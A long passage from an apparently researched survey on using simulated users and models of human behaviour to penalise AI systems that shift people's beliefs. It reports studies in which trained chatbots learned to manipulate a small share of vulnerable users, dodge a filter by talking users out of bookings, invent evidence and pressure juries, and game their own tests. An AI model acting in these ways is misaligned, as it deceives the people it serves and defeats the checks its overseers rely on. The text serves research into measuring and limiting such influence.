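A more ambitious remedy is to train the simulator on what real people said and did. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Training on this data brought a model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of real answers in studies it had not seen. This added realism may or may not improve estimates of effects, but experiments are a promising source of training data because they contain people's responses under more than one condition.

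Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to write replies that a language model could not distinguish from a particular person's. They then showed 360 people pairs of replies, one real and one simulated, along with examples of the real person's writing. These judges picked the simulated reply as the real one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, for Reddit discussions. Wang and colleagues had to cap the reward because, in early runs, the simulator learned to write replies that the judging model rated as more human than the real ones. Passing this test shows that a reply is plausible, but an estimate of influence depends on how often people accept or reject a strong argument, and either response can be plausible.

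Trained simulators also don't reliably carry over to new settings. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations by the user's behaviour, such as making requests or giving feedback, and compared how often each kind occurred among real and simulated users. On their measure, where zero means no difference, two sets of real users asking for coding help differed by 0.028. HumanLM-opinion, a small trained simulator, differed from real users by 0.247, about the same as the best of the much larger general models. But in the customer-service tests by Zhou and colleagues, the same simulator scored 46.9 out of 100 for similarity to people, while the best general model scored 76.0.

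Larger models did not always simulate users more realistically. In the Llama family, the model with 8 billion parameters behaved more like real users than the one with 70 billion. Mehri and colleagues got closer to real users by combining simulators that behave differently, but any fault the simulators share, such as giving in too easily to a sales pitch, could remain.

### Checks before a simulator sets a penalty

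A designer who wants to base a penalty on simulated people should test the differences they predict as well as their answers:

1. Simulate experiments in which real people did not change. A simulator that finds influence there will penalise harmless assistants.
2. Simulate experiments with known effects, and compare the size of the effects as well as their order. Hullman and colleagues explain that a model may have seen older experiments in training, so the test should include ones that took place after its training data ended.
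3. Edit the assistant's messages. Rewording an argument should hardly change the predicted effect, removing its evidence should shrink the effect, and arguing the opposite should reverse it. Li and Ji warn that a simulator can pass this test and still get the size of the effect wrong.
4. Report errors separately for beliefs and actions, for different groups of people and for different tactics. An average over all of Chen's conversations would hide the large error after sales pitches.
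5. Compare forecasts with follow-ups of real people after weeks or months, because a simulator may get the immediate effect right and the fading wrong.
6. Have real people try some of the same assistants. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones, and a report on whether the assistants still rank in the same order. The conversations used for this check should be separate from those used to improve the simulator.

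These checks need a lot of people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, measuring a real effect to within 2 points takes about 1,200 people in each condition.

Researchers can also use human data to correct the simulation directly:

corrected effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (real effect − simulated effect) in a human trial

Suppose a large simulation predicts an effect of 9 points. In a smaller trial, real people shift by 4 points while simulations of the same people shift by 8. The simulations overstate the shift by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 9 − 4, or 5 points. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when this kind of correction gives more precise estimates than human data alone. The gain depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. If simulated and real answers have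 a correlation of 0.2, roughly what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, even an unlimited number of simulated people would reduce the number of real people needed by only about 4%.

The correction is valid for the assistant that people tried in the trial. Training produces many assistants that nobody has tried, so a designer should run a new trial on the final one.

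## How errors in the model lead to wrong penalties and exploitable gaps

A designer who can't run a trial on every candidate assistant has to set the penalty from the model's predictions, so any errors in them affect the penalty. In the earlier example, a person's support for a policy starts at 50, would reach 53 in a month without an assistant, and reaches 58 with one. The penalty should apply to the 5-point difference between 58 and 53.

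### How each error changes the penalty

Most errors can push the penalty in either direction:

| Source of the error | Penalty too large | Penalty too small |
|---|---|---|
| Natural drift | The model ignores it: 8 points | The model credits it with the whole change: 0 points |
| Choice rule | The model assumes people choose half as consistently as they do: 10 points | The model assumes they choose twice as consistently: 2.5 points |
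| Missing variable | Users of the assistant follow the news more than other people: 7 points | They follow it less: 2 points |
| Rate of decay | The model assumes 5% a month instead of 10%: a total of 100 instead of 50 | The model assumes 40% a month: a total of 12.5 |
| Average user | 5 points for someone who shifts by 2 | 5 points for someone who shifts by 32 |

Ignoring drift can also make the penalty too small, as when an assistant holds someone at 50 who would otherwise have fallen to 46.

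The choice rule matters because the designer has to infer the person's opinions from their choices. Suppose the person often chooses between an article for the policy and one against it, and values the first more by a tenth of the amount by which their support exceeds 50. With a consistency β of 1, they pick the favourable article 57% of the time when their support is 53 and 69% of the time when it is 58. A designer who assumes that β is 2 will infer from these percentages that support rose from 51.5 to 54, a shift of 2.5 instead of 5. A designer who assumes that β is 0.5 will infer that it rose from 56 to 66, a shift of 10.

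The missing variable in the table is how closely people follow the news, which raises support for the policy. If people without the assistant follow it less, their support might reach only 51, and a model that uses them as the baseline will attribute 7 points to the assistant. If they follow it more and reach 56, the model will attribute only 2. A model may also omit something that the assistant changes. If it has no variable for emotional attachment, the penalty for making users dependent is zero, however accurate the rest of the model is.

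The total effect of a decaying shift is the sum of its size in each month. If a 5-point shift shrinks by 10% a month, the total is 50 point-months, but a model that assumes it shrinks by 40% a month gives only 12.5.

In the last row, nine people in ten shift by 2 points and the tenth shifts by 32, so the average shift is 5. A penalty on the squared shift would be 25 if it were calculated from a model of the average user, but the average of the squared shifts is 106.

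Errors can also offset each other and go unnoticed. A model that ignores drift and assumes twice the real consistency predicts a shift of 4 points, from 50 to 54, which is close to the correct 5. A designer who tested it only on this assistant might trust it. But if an assistant has no influence, so that its user ends at 53, the same model predicts a shift of 1.5 points instead of 0.

### How far a wrong choice rule can mislead

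The example with β suggests that the size of the mistake depends on how wrong the choice rule is. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine whether a small error in the rule can cause a large error about what a person wants. They represent what the person wants as a list of numbers, θ. The analyst assumes a rule that turns θ into actions, then picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely.

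The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error in the rule. It is zero when the rule gives the same probabilities as the person's real behaviour, and it grows as the two differ more. If a listener picks bebop over a ballad 73% of the time and the rule predicts 70% for someone with her tastes, the divergence is about 0.002.

Hong and colleagues first show that a small divergence doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of θ when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how many seconds of a video someone watches. For any assumed rule, any set of records and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but whose wants the analyst would get badly wrong, with a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible. To construct such a person, they change the probabilities only at the recorded actions. A very narrow spike at 41.3 seconds,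 for example, can make that the person's most likely watching time while adding almost nothing to the total probability, so the divergence hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to coincide exactly with the data.

Their second result limits the damage under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of an option makes some action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If the assumed rule and the person's real behaviour both meet this condition with a strength c, then

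average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average divergence covers the situations the person actually encounters. For the usual choice rule with β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the range of preferences considered, where p is the probability of picking the favourite. If no preference is stronger than 73% to 27%, 2/c is about 10. In the bebop example, the listener values bebop 0.85 units more than ballads, but the analyst infers 0.99. That error of nearly 0.15 is just within the formula's limit.

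The limit is looser for strong preferences, because someone who nearly always picks bebop gives little evidence of how much more she likes it. If p can be as high as 98%, 2/c is about 102, and the same divergence allows an error of about 0.47. The formula limits the squared error, so the analyst has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error.

People who plan ahead are harder to model. When someone misjudges how the world responds to their actions, the upper bound on the divergence grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much they value each step relative to the one before. This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

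Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a model of human behavior affect the goals inferred with it, using simple navigation tasks and a game of landing a spacecraft. They simulated people who underestimated chance, cared too much about immediate rewards or were still learning. Smaller differences between the assumed and actual behavior went with smaller errors about these people's goals. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, many of whom crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The inferred goal became more accurate as the researchers made the assumed rule for behavior more like a network trained to imitate these players. This is encouraging, but the players had a fixed goal that the researchers knew, whereas a user's preferences are hidden and may change.

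The kind of error may matter more than its size. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), inferences were much worse when the model assumed ordinary noisy choice but people had some other bias. They were often much better when the model assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength. The 2022 recommender study tested a wrong choice model by changing only the strength, which may help explain why its estimates held up so well.

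The formula leaves two problems for a penalty. It assumes that the right choice rule would be enough to infer the person's wants from the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that an analyst can't take this for granted. It also limits the error in θ but not the loss from acting on a wrong θ. Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments a small error about what a person wants can lead to a large loss, so no general limit on that loss is possible. A training procedure that searches over many policies may find those situations.

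### Why optimisation can make the errors worse

The worry about such a search rests on three premises:

1. The penalty depends on the shift that the model predicts, not on the shift that occurs.
2. The model's errors differ from one policy to another.
3. Training looks for the policy with the highest estimated score, and so favours policies whose harm the model underpredicts.

If all three hold, the winning policy will tend to shift people more than the model predicts, and it may be worse than a policy that training rejected. Suppose a designer has three candidates and subtracts λ times the predicted shift from each one's task value:

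| Policy | Task value | True shift | Predicted shift | Estimated score (λ = 1) | True score (λ = 1) | Estimated score (λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | −10 |
| C | 15 | 12 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 12 |

With λ at 1, the designer picks C, although its true score is the lowest of the three. A cautious designer might triple the weight, but this widens C's estimated lead over A from 6 to 8, while C's true score falls to −21. The lead is 5 + λ, because C has 5 points more task value than A and a predicted shift 1 point smaller, so no weight can make the designer choose A. If the model had predicted a shift of 3 for C, still only a quarter of the true shift, a weight above 5 would have put A ahead of C. Raising the weight helps only if the model predicts a larger shift for the more harmful policy.

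The model is nearly right about A and B, and a designer choosing between only those two would correctly pick A. The model's error about C does no harm until the search reaches C.

A penalty on shifts has to use predictions when nobody has measured the shifts, which is true for most policies in a training run. A designer could instead penalise something visible in the messages, such as invented facts. The score would then depend on how reliably a person or another model detects them, so the errors would come from detection instead of prediction.

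Some errors affect every policy equally. If the model overstated every shift by 3 points, every score would fall by the same amount and the same policy would win. Ignoring drift, however, can change which policy wins. When a person would have drifted from 50 to 53 anyway, a model without drift overstates the shift by 3 both for an assistant that takes them to 58 (8 instead of 5) and for one that has no influence (3 instead of 0). But it predicts no shift for an assistant that holds them at 50, although that assistant has shifted them by 3. The error therefore favours assistants that work against the drift.

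Learned models are also likely to have larger errors for some policies than for others. Carroll and colleagues warn that their estimates can be less accurate when a new policy puts users in situations unlike those in the log, and their model overrated the recommenders that shifted simulated users most. Any log is likely to contain little data relevant to a policy that influences people in a new way.

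Optimisation tends to select policies that the model overrates, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose many policies have the same true score, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the model will overestimate the top-scoring of ten policies by about 8 points, and the top-scoring of a thousand by about 16. Searching through more policies therefore makes the winner's estimated score less reliable, even if the model is right on average.

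The search can still find better policies when the model's errors are only random. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of 5, the best-looking of a thousand policies will on average seem 23 points better than a typical one, and about half of that advantage will be real. The outcome is much worse when errors grow with harm, as they do for C. Policies in a real training run also resemble one another, so the model may make similar errors about many of them.

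Training may also fail to find a policy that would exploit the model. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues note that a system may not act on an incentive to influence people because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training settles on a different solution. Experiments are needed to determine how often training finds such policies.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

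In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn approval from users simulated by language models. Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they would give good feedback for harmful responses. In conversations about personal problems, the chatbots learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving nearly everyone else suitable advice, even when gameable users made up only 2% of the population. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change. A penalty based on average shifts could miss it too, because even large shifts in 2% of users barely change the average.

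Williams and colleagues also tried using a language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often helped. In a booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had gone through, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. This closely matches the exploitation argument, since training replaced a behaviour that the filter caught with one that it often missed.

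Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on the set-up. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the 2024 tasks and trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, with half of the simulated users gameable. They measured how much more harmful each model's responses were to gameable users than to others. This gap tended to shrink with model size when the models acted as a life coach (rank correlation −0.84), but to grow with size when they gave general advice (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72).

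Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the tasks, including the chatbot's role and how openly the prompt marked a user as gameable. As a life coach, the chatbot received a description of the user's character, while in the other tasks it had to infer from the user's writing who was gameable, which larger models may do better. All 11 models are small and, as of late 2026, old, so the trend may not continue in current models.

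The study also gives two reasons why training may not lead to harm. First, safe responses in the life-coach task could also earn high rewards, for instance through their tone, and the larger models mostly earned them that way. Second, the outcome depends on the training method. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model write five responses to the same prompt and learn from the differences between them, so a harmful response that the model almost never writes is unlikely to be rewarded. Williams and colleagues instead collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a single unusual success could influence training.

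General tests can detect the effects of a larger share of biased users. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that one small model became substantially less honest on a deception benchmark after training on feedback from simulated users, nearly 40% of whom were biased.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models directly for changing a simulated person's belief. The model acted as prosecutor in cases from historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence, and another language model played the juror. After each of three rounds, the juror reported its probability of convicting. When the juror started at 10%, one model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after, and another raised it by 37 before and 86 after.

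The prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards. They also invented more claims on tasks they had not been trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. Some of this may have been error rather than deceit, because the trained models were also worse at recognising invented claims when asked about them.

To find out what the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues looked for 42 persuasive tactics in 8,800 simulated trials, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most strongly linked to conviction. Logical argument was also linked to conviction, so honest tactics could earn a high reward too, but the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

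A system can also become too closely fitted to one simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares agents trained on two versions of the same simulated user, one that behaved almost identically every time and one that varied more at random. The agent trained on the predictable version kept earning high rewards from it, but did worse and worse with a user simulated by a different model. The agent trained on the varied version earned less during training, so it would have looked worse by training reward alone. But its performance with the other simulated user held steady or improved as training went on, and eventually surpassed the first agent's.

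### Exploiting a simulator and influencing people

In these experiments, training rewarded systems for the feedback or responses they got from simulated people. A system can do well in such training by finding whatever influences the simulator, even if it would not influence a person. One prosecutor in the study by Wei and colleagues learned phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Such phrases may work on a language model that has to report a probability after each round, but a human juror might find them odd. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a simulated user who tends to agree can teach a system to win that user's approval instead of doing its task.

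Invented evidence is more likely to work on people, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

A penalty reverses the incentive. When training subtracts the simulated shift from the score, a system gains by moving real people in ways that the simulator doesn't register:

| Effect on simulated people | Effect on real people | When training rewards the simulated shift | When training penalises the simulated shift |
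|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The system learns to influence people | The penalty works |
| Large | Small | The system exploits the simulator | The penalty falls on a harmless system |
| Small | Large | Training has little reason to find it | The system escapes the penalty |

Most of the evidence comes from training that rewarded simulated reactions. It supports the argument's premise about optimisation by showing that training can find a simulator's weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a penalised system would find ways to influence people that the simulator misses. As of late 2026, no one seems to have tested this with real people. In the closest test, the booking task, the chatbot got round a check on its behaviour, but its users were simulated.

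A penalised system might exploit known faults in simulators. In the r/changemyview study, purely emotional replies persuaded language models much less often than people, although such replies were rare in the data. If that holds more widely, an assistant whose penalty is calculated using one of those models could reduce it by replacing arguments with emotional appeals, even if these moved real users just as much. To gain from the change, the assistant would also need some reward for influencing real users, such as their approval or continued use.

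Feedback from real users, not just simulated ones, can reward a chatbot for flattery. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, including two that the researchers had trained on the earlier ratings. People preferred the trained chatbots, which were wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. *PRISM-X* measured what people liked, not how their beliefs or preferences changed, and it presents long-term harm as a concern rather than a finding.

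They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order overall, but they predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. They were also more influenced than the real participants by a response's position on the screen, and their conversations developed differently. A designer could use such a simulation to compare finished chatbots but would have little reason to trust its predictions about a particular user.

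Training with simulated users can still produce systems that work well for people. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), tests with people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a method that trains agents on simulated users in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a simulator trained on human conversations to show 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in tests with nine other simulated users. This second result shows only that skills carry over between simulators. Both results also concern how well agents perform their tasks, which can improve while the agents' influence on users goes unmeasured.

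Researchers have to test a system on people to find out whether it influences them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India that measured changes in both beliefs and behaviour. It also separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how well those tactics work. Wei and colleagues found an increase in invented claims, which is evidence about how often a model uses such tactics, but only an experiment with human jurors could show how many would convict because of those claims.

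## Ways to limit influence with a weaker model of the person

Models of people are often wrong about influence, so a designer may prefer a method that does not need a full user dynamics model. These methods still require some knowledge about people, and most sacrifice some useful behaviour.

### Training as if the system had no effect on the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing a system's reward for changing people rather than adding a penalty for it. They divide the situation into a protected part, such as a user's political beliefs, and everything else. They call the protected part "delicate", meaning that designers can't easily say what it should be and that a system could easily do harm by influencing it on purpose.

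In their causal diagram, arrows run from the system's action to both parts, and from both parts to the reward. Each part also affects both parts at the next step. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore delete the arrows into the protected part from the action and from everything else. The protected part still affects the reward, but in training it follows a course that doesn't depend on the system:

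score of an action = expected reward if the system takes it while the protected part develops as it would under a default action

Suppose a recommender can show a user ordinary articles or provocative ones that would change her politics. The provocative articles may put her off at first, or they may appeal to her at once:

| Articles | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2, user as changed | Clicks in week 2, user as she was |
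|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Provocative, unappealing at first | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Provocative, appealing at once | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Training on total clicks favours the provocative articles in both cases, because they get 12 or 17 clicks and the ordinary ones get 10. A path-specific objective uses the last column for week 2. The unappealing articles then score 4, so the recommender shows ordinary ones. But the appealing articles score 14, so the recommender shows them and the user still changes, even though the objective no longer rewards changing her.

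Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where users become more interested in whatever they see. They tried three ways of setting the protected course: simulating a random recommender, assuming a rule for natural drift, and freezing preferences at their starting values. All three slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random. The method is therefore safe only if the protected part is what they call stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, but know of no general way to prove stability.

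A system that scores every outcome by a person's original preferences can even push the person away from those preferences, as an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he is.

Freezing preferences at their starting values removes the need to predict how people change. The designer must still know those values and estimate how the unchanged person would have responded, since the clicks in the last column of the table never happen. The other two versions also need a forecast of how people would develop without the system. Farquhar and colleagues note that when there is more than one step, even experiments can't identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions. The calculation combines a world that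 has responded to one action with a person who has responded to another, which no experiment can produce.

The designer also has to decide what to protect. If they protect all of a student's beliefs, an AI maths tutor gets no credit for the right answers its teaching makes possible.

### Looking only one step ahead

If training rewards a system only for a person's immediate response, the designer doesn't need to forecast how that person will change. But training this way doesn't prevent clickbait, and Krueger and colleagues found that selecting successful learners can bring back long-term incentives. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies may recreate this process by repeatedly retraining a short-sighted recommender and adjusting it in ways that raise profits.

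Krueger and colleagues tried to block this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. The method worked in two simple tests but not in their news simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the method in that simulation, the drift was smaller at first because swapping slowed learning. Later, swapping made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift.

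Two older simulations show that recommenders can change users without any planning. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item rises a little after each click and falls a little each time she ignores it. One recommender showed the five items that interested her most at that moment. Her strongest interests and the items shown soon narrowed to the five that gained most from clicks. Random recommendations also led to extreme interests, but slowly. Curmei and colleagues criticise this model for letting interest grow without limit, so the simulation is evidence only about how recommenders change the speed at which interests become extreme.

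Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often each item appears, which requires a steady supply of new ones. In their simulation, one showing changes interest by at most 0.01, so a limit of 50 showings keeps the total change for any item within 0.5. A designer would need to know only the largest effect one showing can have. But the simulation assumes that items don't affect interest in one another, and fifty different videos with the same message could have as much effect as fifty showings of one.

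In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) instead kept users' preferences fixed, so only their behaviour could change. When recommenders were trained once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would produce. When recommenders were repeatedly retrained on choices that their own recommendations had influenced, the choices stayed too similar, without a matching benefit to users. A shorter planning horizon would not break this feedback loop, because the recommenders in the simulation did not plan ahead.

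Many chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their replies, which can reward what pleases people in the moment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested preference models, which predict such ratings and are used to train chatbots. The researchers generated several replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The preference model sometimes gave the highest score to a reply that could disempower the user, for instance by making a value judgement on the user's behalf, even when a better one was available. The paper proposes rewarding empowerment directly, but that would require predicting which replies leave people more capable in the long run.

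*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses an overseer's judgement for this kind of prediction. The method trains a system on its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful each step will be later. Actual later outcomes don't affect a step's reward, so the system gains nothing from a long plan whose value the overseer can't see. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. The new method prevented this, and the resulting programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

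None of the experiments in the *MONA* paper involved influence on users' beliefs or preferences. To limit such influence, the overseer would have to forecast how each message is likely to affect a user over the following months, as a user dynamics model does. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't prevent flattery within a single reply, and that a system could still gain by manipulating the overseer. The method may also prevent a system from learning good strategies that overseers don't understand, and the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

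### Penalties that allow for uncertainty

When several models of the person fit the data, a designer can base the penalty on whichever one predicts the largest shift. Suppose three models disagree about three assistants, and the score is task value minus shift:

| Assistant | Task value | Shift predicted by models 1, 2 and 3 | True shift | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 8 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 7 |
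| Answers with explanations | 12 | 2, 3, 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Persuasive answers | 15 | 1, 11, 13 | 11 | 4 |

A designer who trusts model 1 will choose the persuasive assistant, which has the lowest true score. If the designer instead uses the largest prediction for each assistant, the scores are 6, 3 and 2, and the designer will choose plain answers. This choice avoids the persuasive assistant but also rules out the one that explains its answers, which gives up 4 points of task value to avoid 1 point of real influence.

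*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes minimising worst-case regret, which people often consider a less conservative rule. An assistant's regret under a model is the difference between its score and the best score available if that model is right. The largest regrets here are 7 for plain answers, 4 for explanations and 5 for persuasion, so the designer would choose explanations. But if the persuasive assistant's task value were 18, its largest regret would be 2 and the rule would select it, although its true score would still be lower than the explaining assistant's. Neither rule accounts for kinds of influence that none of the models includes, and training may lead the assistant to use them.

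Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider an even more cautious rule, which accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could result would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. In their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, only doing nothing passes. This rule also requires knowing which versions of a person are possible and what each would want, so it is no easier to apply than a penalty.

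A designer can sometimes calculate bounds on the size of a shift without any model of how people change. Suppose a company gives an assistant to a random half of its volunteers and surveys everyone a year later. Everyone without the assistant answers, and 50% of them support some policy. Only 70% of those with the assistant answer, and 60% of those who answer support the policy. Support among everyone with the assistant is then 42% if all the missing people oppose the policy and 72% if they all support it, so the assistant may have shifted support by anything from −8 to +22 percentage points. If 95% had answered, with the same 60% support among them, the range would be +7 to +12 points. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

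Research on choosing treatments offers several rules for acting on such ranges. Suppose a new feature's benefit, after subtracting a penalty for influence, is between −2 and 6. A pessimistic rule in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) chooses the option with the largest lower bound, so the designer leaves the feature out. The same paper warns that a range can be correct but too wide to support a useful decision. The regret rule in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) uses the midpoint of the range, which is 2, so the designer adds the feature. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds that randomizing can reduce the worst-case regret further when the range includes zero. The designer would then give the feature to a random 75% of users, which lowers the worst-case regret from 2 to 1.5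 and creates a comparison group.

A company needs to know even less about people if it keeps a new system's behavior close to that of an old system whose effects it has already measured. If a new chatbot changes one reply in 1,000 and each user gets 100 replies a month, about 90% of users will get exactly the replies that the old chatbot would have given that month. Average opinion on a 100-point scale therefore can't differ by more than about 10 points from what it would have been with the old chatbot. This guarantee is weak, but a limit that strict would still rule out most improvements. The new chatbot would also keep whatever influence the old one had. For recommenders, Dean and Morgenstern's content mixes can keep a person's tastes nearly constant, but only if the designer knows the person's initial taste and how tastes respond to content.

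### Measuring influence after release

A company can check how a released system influences people by withholding it from a random group and surveying people with and without it at the same times. This requires no model of how people change, but the company has to ask about the right beliefs and preferences.

The company should also decide in advance what result would make it stop. Suppose the limit is 3 points, and a survey estimates a shift of 2 with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 5. The system stays in use if the rule is to stop only when the whole interval is above 3, but the company has to stop if the rule is to continue only when the whole interval is below 3. The second rule is safer because the company can't keep a system running by measuring its influence badly. Under the first rule, repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. When there is no effect, a company that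 tests for one five times as data accumulate, at the usual 5% level, will still find one about 14% of the time.

Small effects require large samples. Measuring a shift to within 1 point, instead of the 2 points in the earlier example, takes about 4,800 people in each group. Surveying the same people before they get the system would reduce this to about 1,700 per group if their earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8.

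Rare harms are much harder to detect. If a real chatbot shifted only a vulnerable 2% of its users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a 20-point shift in each of them would move the average by 0.4 points. Measuring the average to within 0.4 points would take about 30,000 people per group if no ratings were taken beforehand. If a severe harm affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 1,200 users has about a 30% chance of including no cases.

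Slow harms can grow while the company waits for results. Suppose a shift grows by 1 point a month and the limit is 4 points. If the company surveys people every three months and takes a month to analyse the answers, it will discover the problem in month 7, when the shift has reached 7 points. Stopping the system then may not reverse the change. If the company replaces its model every four months, the results will also combine the effects of two models, one of which is no longer in use.

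People should be able to refuse to take part, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. Telling participants that the study is about influence may also make them wary. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that asking people whether a system has changed them can make them more likely to say yes. They suggest asking users in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. Companies may not want to act on the answers, since a user who wants to spend less time on a platform is worth less to it.

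Some of this testing already happens before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* extends experiments that Google reported in 2025 for its Gemini 3 Pro model, and gives participants decisions with real stakes. Such experiments can show how a model is able to influence people, but not how months of ordinary use will change them. Kalra's study of 8 million users in India shows that a platform can run a randomised experiment on a very large scale, although all the users kept the app. As of late 2026, no AI company seems to have published long-term results from a comparison group without its chatbot.

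Outside researchers can rarely fill this gap, because they need a company's permission to study its system from the inside. A company that finds its product manipulates people also has a strong reason not to publish the result. Carroll and colleagues therefore recommend audits, more democratic control of these systems, and better technical measures of manipulation.
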